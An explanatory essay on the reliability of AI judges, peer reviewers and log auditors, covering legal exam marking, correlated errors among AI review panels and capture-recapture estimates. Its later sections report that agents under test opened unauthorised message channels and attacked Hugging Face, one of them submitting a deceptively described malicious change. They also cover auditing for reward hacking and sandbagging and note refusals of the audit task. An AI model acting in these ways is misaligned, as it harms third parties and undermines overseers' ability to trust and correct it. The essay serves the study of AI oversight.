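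In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three models the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. The models had the same time limits as human candidates, and nobody corrected their answers. On 50 multiple-choice questions, with a searchable library of laws and rulings, GPT-4.1 got 74% right and the Polish model Bielik got 70%. Claude 4 Sonnet submitted only 30 answers in the time allowed, 20 of them correct. The examiners had expected scores above 90%.

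In the second part, the models wrote a judgment on a set case. The official jury marked the three judgments out of 100, with a pass mark of 50. GPT-4o then marked them using the official criteria and the correct legal analysis of the case.

| Author of the judgment | Total from jury | Total from GPT-4o | Use of legal provisions, jury (out of 30) | Use of legal provisions, GPT-4o (out of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
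| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

GPT-4o's marks differ from the jury's by far more than taste could explain, and some of the jury's objections were factual. Models cited provisions that don't exist, and Bielik dated its judgment before the appeal it was deciding. GPT-4o still gave Bielik 15 of 20 points for the construction of the judgment, while the jury gave it 1. The jury admitted that the judgments had looked correct at first glance and that it found the faults only on closer reading.

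GPT-4o failed even though it had the correct analysis. In the finance test by Krumdick and colleagues, a correct reference was enough to bring AI judges close to the human experts, but a finance answer is often short enough to compare with the reference directly. A legal judgment can reach the right outcome through bad reasoning, so the AI judge has to check whether each cited article applies to the case. The reference doesn't settle this if it cites different articles.

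This is strong evidence that GPT-4o is a bad verifier, but weak evidence of a shared blind spot. GPT-4o didn't mark any judgments by human candidates, so it may be just as generous to people. It also gave Claude a higher mark than it gave GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model. The comparison covers one case and three texts. The jury presumably knew that AI had written them, which may have made it stricter.

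The models did much better on narrow questions. GPT-4.1 averaged about 98% accuracy over 101 cases on questions such as when an appeal had been filed or what fee was due. But high accuracy is easy to reach when problems are rare. Only 4% of the appeals were late, so a model that called every appeal on time would be right 96% of the time.

### Eight models review the same papers

The organisers of the AAAI-26 conference on AI added a labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers, according to *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026).

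In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Yuxiang Wei and colleagues (2026) had up to eight AI models from different families review 1,404 past submissions to six machine-learning conferences. Individual models' scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as closely as another human's did. But a panel of all eight scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and its combined reviews missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that the human reviewers had raised.

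The panel was worth so little because the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as people's. Suppose one model is as accurate as one person, and errors have a correlation of 0.1 between people and 0.35 between models. Averaging the scores of eight models then removes as much error as averaging those of 2.7 people, and even an unlimited number of models would match only 3.6 people.

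Wei and colleagues also simulated the later stages of reviewing, in which authors reply, reviewers discuss the paper and an area chair decides. The models' ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. The researchers tried six remedies, among them more varied models, a list of missed weaknesses and instructions not to conform. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

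In a further test, nine models acted as area chairs. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) reports that all nine went against the conference's actual decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the original human reviews. Models that read the human reviews should agree with the conference more often, whether or not its decisions were right, because the people who made those decisions had read the same reviews. This explains part of the difference.

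People also converge in discussion without becoming more accurate. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites a study of grant reviewing that found discussion increased agreement within panels but reduced it between them. In another study, of 65 medical proposals, agreement between two panels was equally poor with and without discussion (a kappa of 0.23 in both cases). The AI panel therefore differs from human panels more in how correlated its members are before discussion than in how much they conform.

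### Human reviewers as a yardstick

All these results measure agreement with people, and people disagree a lot about papers. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two separate committees. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) reports that of the papers one committee accepted, the other did not accept 49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021. The committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.55 to 0.59. If their errors were independent, even a perfect judge of the quality both were trying to measure would have a correlation of only about 0.75 with either committee, which is the square root of the correlation between the two committees.

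A human score that is too low can make independent models look alike, just as a mistake in an answer key can, because all eight will appear to overrate the paper. Comparing the models with human reviewers, as Wei and colleagues did, guards against this to some extent, but not where people share a taste or prejudice that the models lack, because the reviewers' agreement is then mistaken for accuracy.

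Human reviewers also raise weaknesses that are not errors in the paper. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found that human reviewers focus on novelty and clarity of writing, while its own AI reviewing system and GPT-5.1 focus more on whether the results are valid. Some of the 33–47% may therefore be complaints about presentation. The main measure of omissions also does not count problems that only the models raised, some of which may be real. *Beyond Imitation* avoids relying on human opinion by planting errors in papers and counting how many a reviewer finds, though planted errors tend to be easier to catch than natural ones.

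Other flaws in the comparison with human reviews probably make the models look better than they are. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) warns that papers submitted to the ICLR conference from 2021 to 2024 have been public for years together with their reviews, so models have probably trained on them. Reviewers may also have used AI to write their reviews, in which case a model's agreement with them is partly agreement with another model. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* cites an estimate that reviewers used AI to write at least 15.8% of the reviews at ICLR 2024.

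King and Worthington reach a much more favourable conclusion about AI reviewers. They found that AI reviews were better, on every measure they could construct, than reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors had considered unusually good. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that an AI judge and former journal editors both preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases. A bias towards text like its own could explain the AI judge's preference, but not the editors'.

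The two studies are compatible, because one AI review can be better than one human review even if seven more AI reviews add little to it. Also, an editor comparing two reviews can't mark either down for missing a flaw the editor hasn't noticed.

Most of the papers in these studies probably had human authors, so the results show that AI reviewers share blind spots with one another, but not whether they share them with an AI author. The evidence on AI-written papers is thinner and mixed. *Can AI replace human paper reviewers*, an analysis made with AI tools, covers 751 reviews in which three AI systems assessed AI-written papers. The systems scored papers about one point higher than people did. Every review stated the maximum confidence, even when two systems had reached opposite conclusions about the same paper, so readers could not use stated confidence to tell which reviews to doubt.

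By contrast, Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) describes data from Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI text. In those data, AI reviews scored fully AI-generated papers about a point lower than fully human-written ones. But the AI-generated papers may have been much worse, in which case the reviewers could still have been too lenient with them. The position paper *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports a more informative test, which changed only the wording of papers. AI reviewers' scores could rise significantly after a language model rewrote a paper. AI reviewers may therefore favor AI-written prose even if they give weak AI-generated research lower scores.

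### Auditing the logs of other agents

Records of AI agents' actions are often too long for people to read, so investigators have models read them. The most detailed account of this is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks found an unauthorised way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to work out what the agents had done and why.

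They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (short pieces of text) long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed other agents. About 5% of the agents under investigation had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, and nearly all the others had run on an unreleased OpenAI model. This was therefore mostly same-family verification, with a little self-verification.

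The investigators checked the analysis by hand where they could. The agents had to reconstruct the times of individual actions, and the investigators could compare these with exact times that OpenAI supplied for 20 actions. They had no such outside data for most conclusions. The excerpts were hard to understand without a lot of context, and the analysis ran to well over a thousand pages, often without highlighting the most important findings. METR concedes that its researchers had to defer substantially to the agents.

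They caught some errors, though not always quickly. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. These errors look like ordinary unreliability. METR believes that a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in the available time without AI.

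GPT-5.6 Sol also often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which looks more like a shared blind spot. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, it moved further from their own reading, suggesting that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change.

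This one case is consistent with correlated errors, but it doesn't show that the models erred because they are related. Any model that reads a very long account written from one side might start to accept that side's reasons, a form of anchoring. To separate the two explanations, investigators would have to give the same transcripts to models from other developers and compare all the summaries with a careful human reading. METR found no specific sign that its analysis agents had deliberately misled it, but it couldn't rule this out and wasn't confident that it would have noticed.

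Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, reran an earlier METR test on five models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, using logs that people had already labelled. The models looked for reward hacking, where an agent cheats on its task, and sandbagging, where an agent hides what it can do. At a threshold that flagged 5% of innocent logs, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to do the task with the original prompt.

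How useful such an auditor is depends on how common the misbehaviour is. The table applies the sandbagging figures to 10,000 logs.

| Logs with sandbagging | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 450 | 64% |
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 495 | 14% |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 500 | 2% |

Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested don't seem suitable where catching nearly every case is very important, but appear extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The second claim holds best when misbehaviour is fairly common. In the middle row, the auditor flags 5.75% of all logs. If the false alarm rate is exactly 5%, an analyst can work back from this to the true sandbagging rate of 1%. If the false alarm rate is really 4.5%, the same calculation gives a sandbagging rate of 1.7%, and if it is 5.5%, the result is 0.3%.

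The test also provides little evidence about errors that auditors share with the agents they audit. Researchers typically produced the sandbagging by instructing a model to sabotage its task and then deleting the instruction from its written reasoning, so these cases may differ from sandbagging that arises on its own. The answer key consists of human labels, so if an auditor found misbehaviour that the human reviewers had missed, the test would count it as a false alarm. Hall and Thompson list whether a model can faithfully audit another model from the same company as one of the field's two main questions, and they were only beginning to work on it in October 2026.

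### Errors that leave no trace

Records include only the errors that somebody noticed. METR could list the mistakes its researchers caught, but any mistake by the analysis agents that the researchers accepted would appear in the report as a finding. Counting known failures therefore underestimates shared errors most where the verifier is least able to recognise them.

Statisticians have a method for estimating how many items two searches have both missed. Ecologists use it to count animals, and software engineers have used it to estimate the number of undiscovered bugs. If the first search finds *a* errors, the second finds *b*, and *m* of these are the same, the estimated total is

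a × b / m

If a second search finds 80% of the errors the first one found, it has probably found about 80% of all errors, assuming the two searches are independent. If they share a blind spot, both miss the same errors, and the estimate overstates the share found.

Suppose a set of logs contains 100 errors, and two models can recognise only the same 50 of them. Each model independently finds 40 of those 50, and 32 of the errors are found by both. The formula gives 40 × 40 / 32 = 50 errors in total. The models have found 48 different errors between them, so the analyst concludes that about two remain, when there are really 52.

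Adding a third model with the same blind spot would make the estimate look more secure without changing it. A person who can recognise the other 52 could find some of them by rereading a random sample of the logs that both models passed. In METR's investigation, even recognising such cases was difficult, because the researchers often couldn't interpret an excerpt without reading much of the surrounding transcript.
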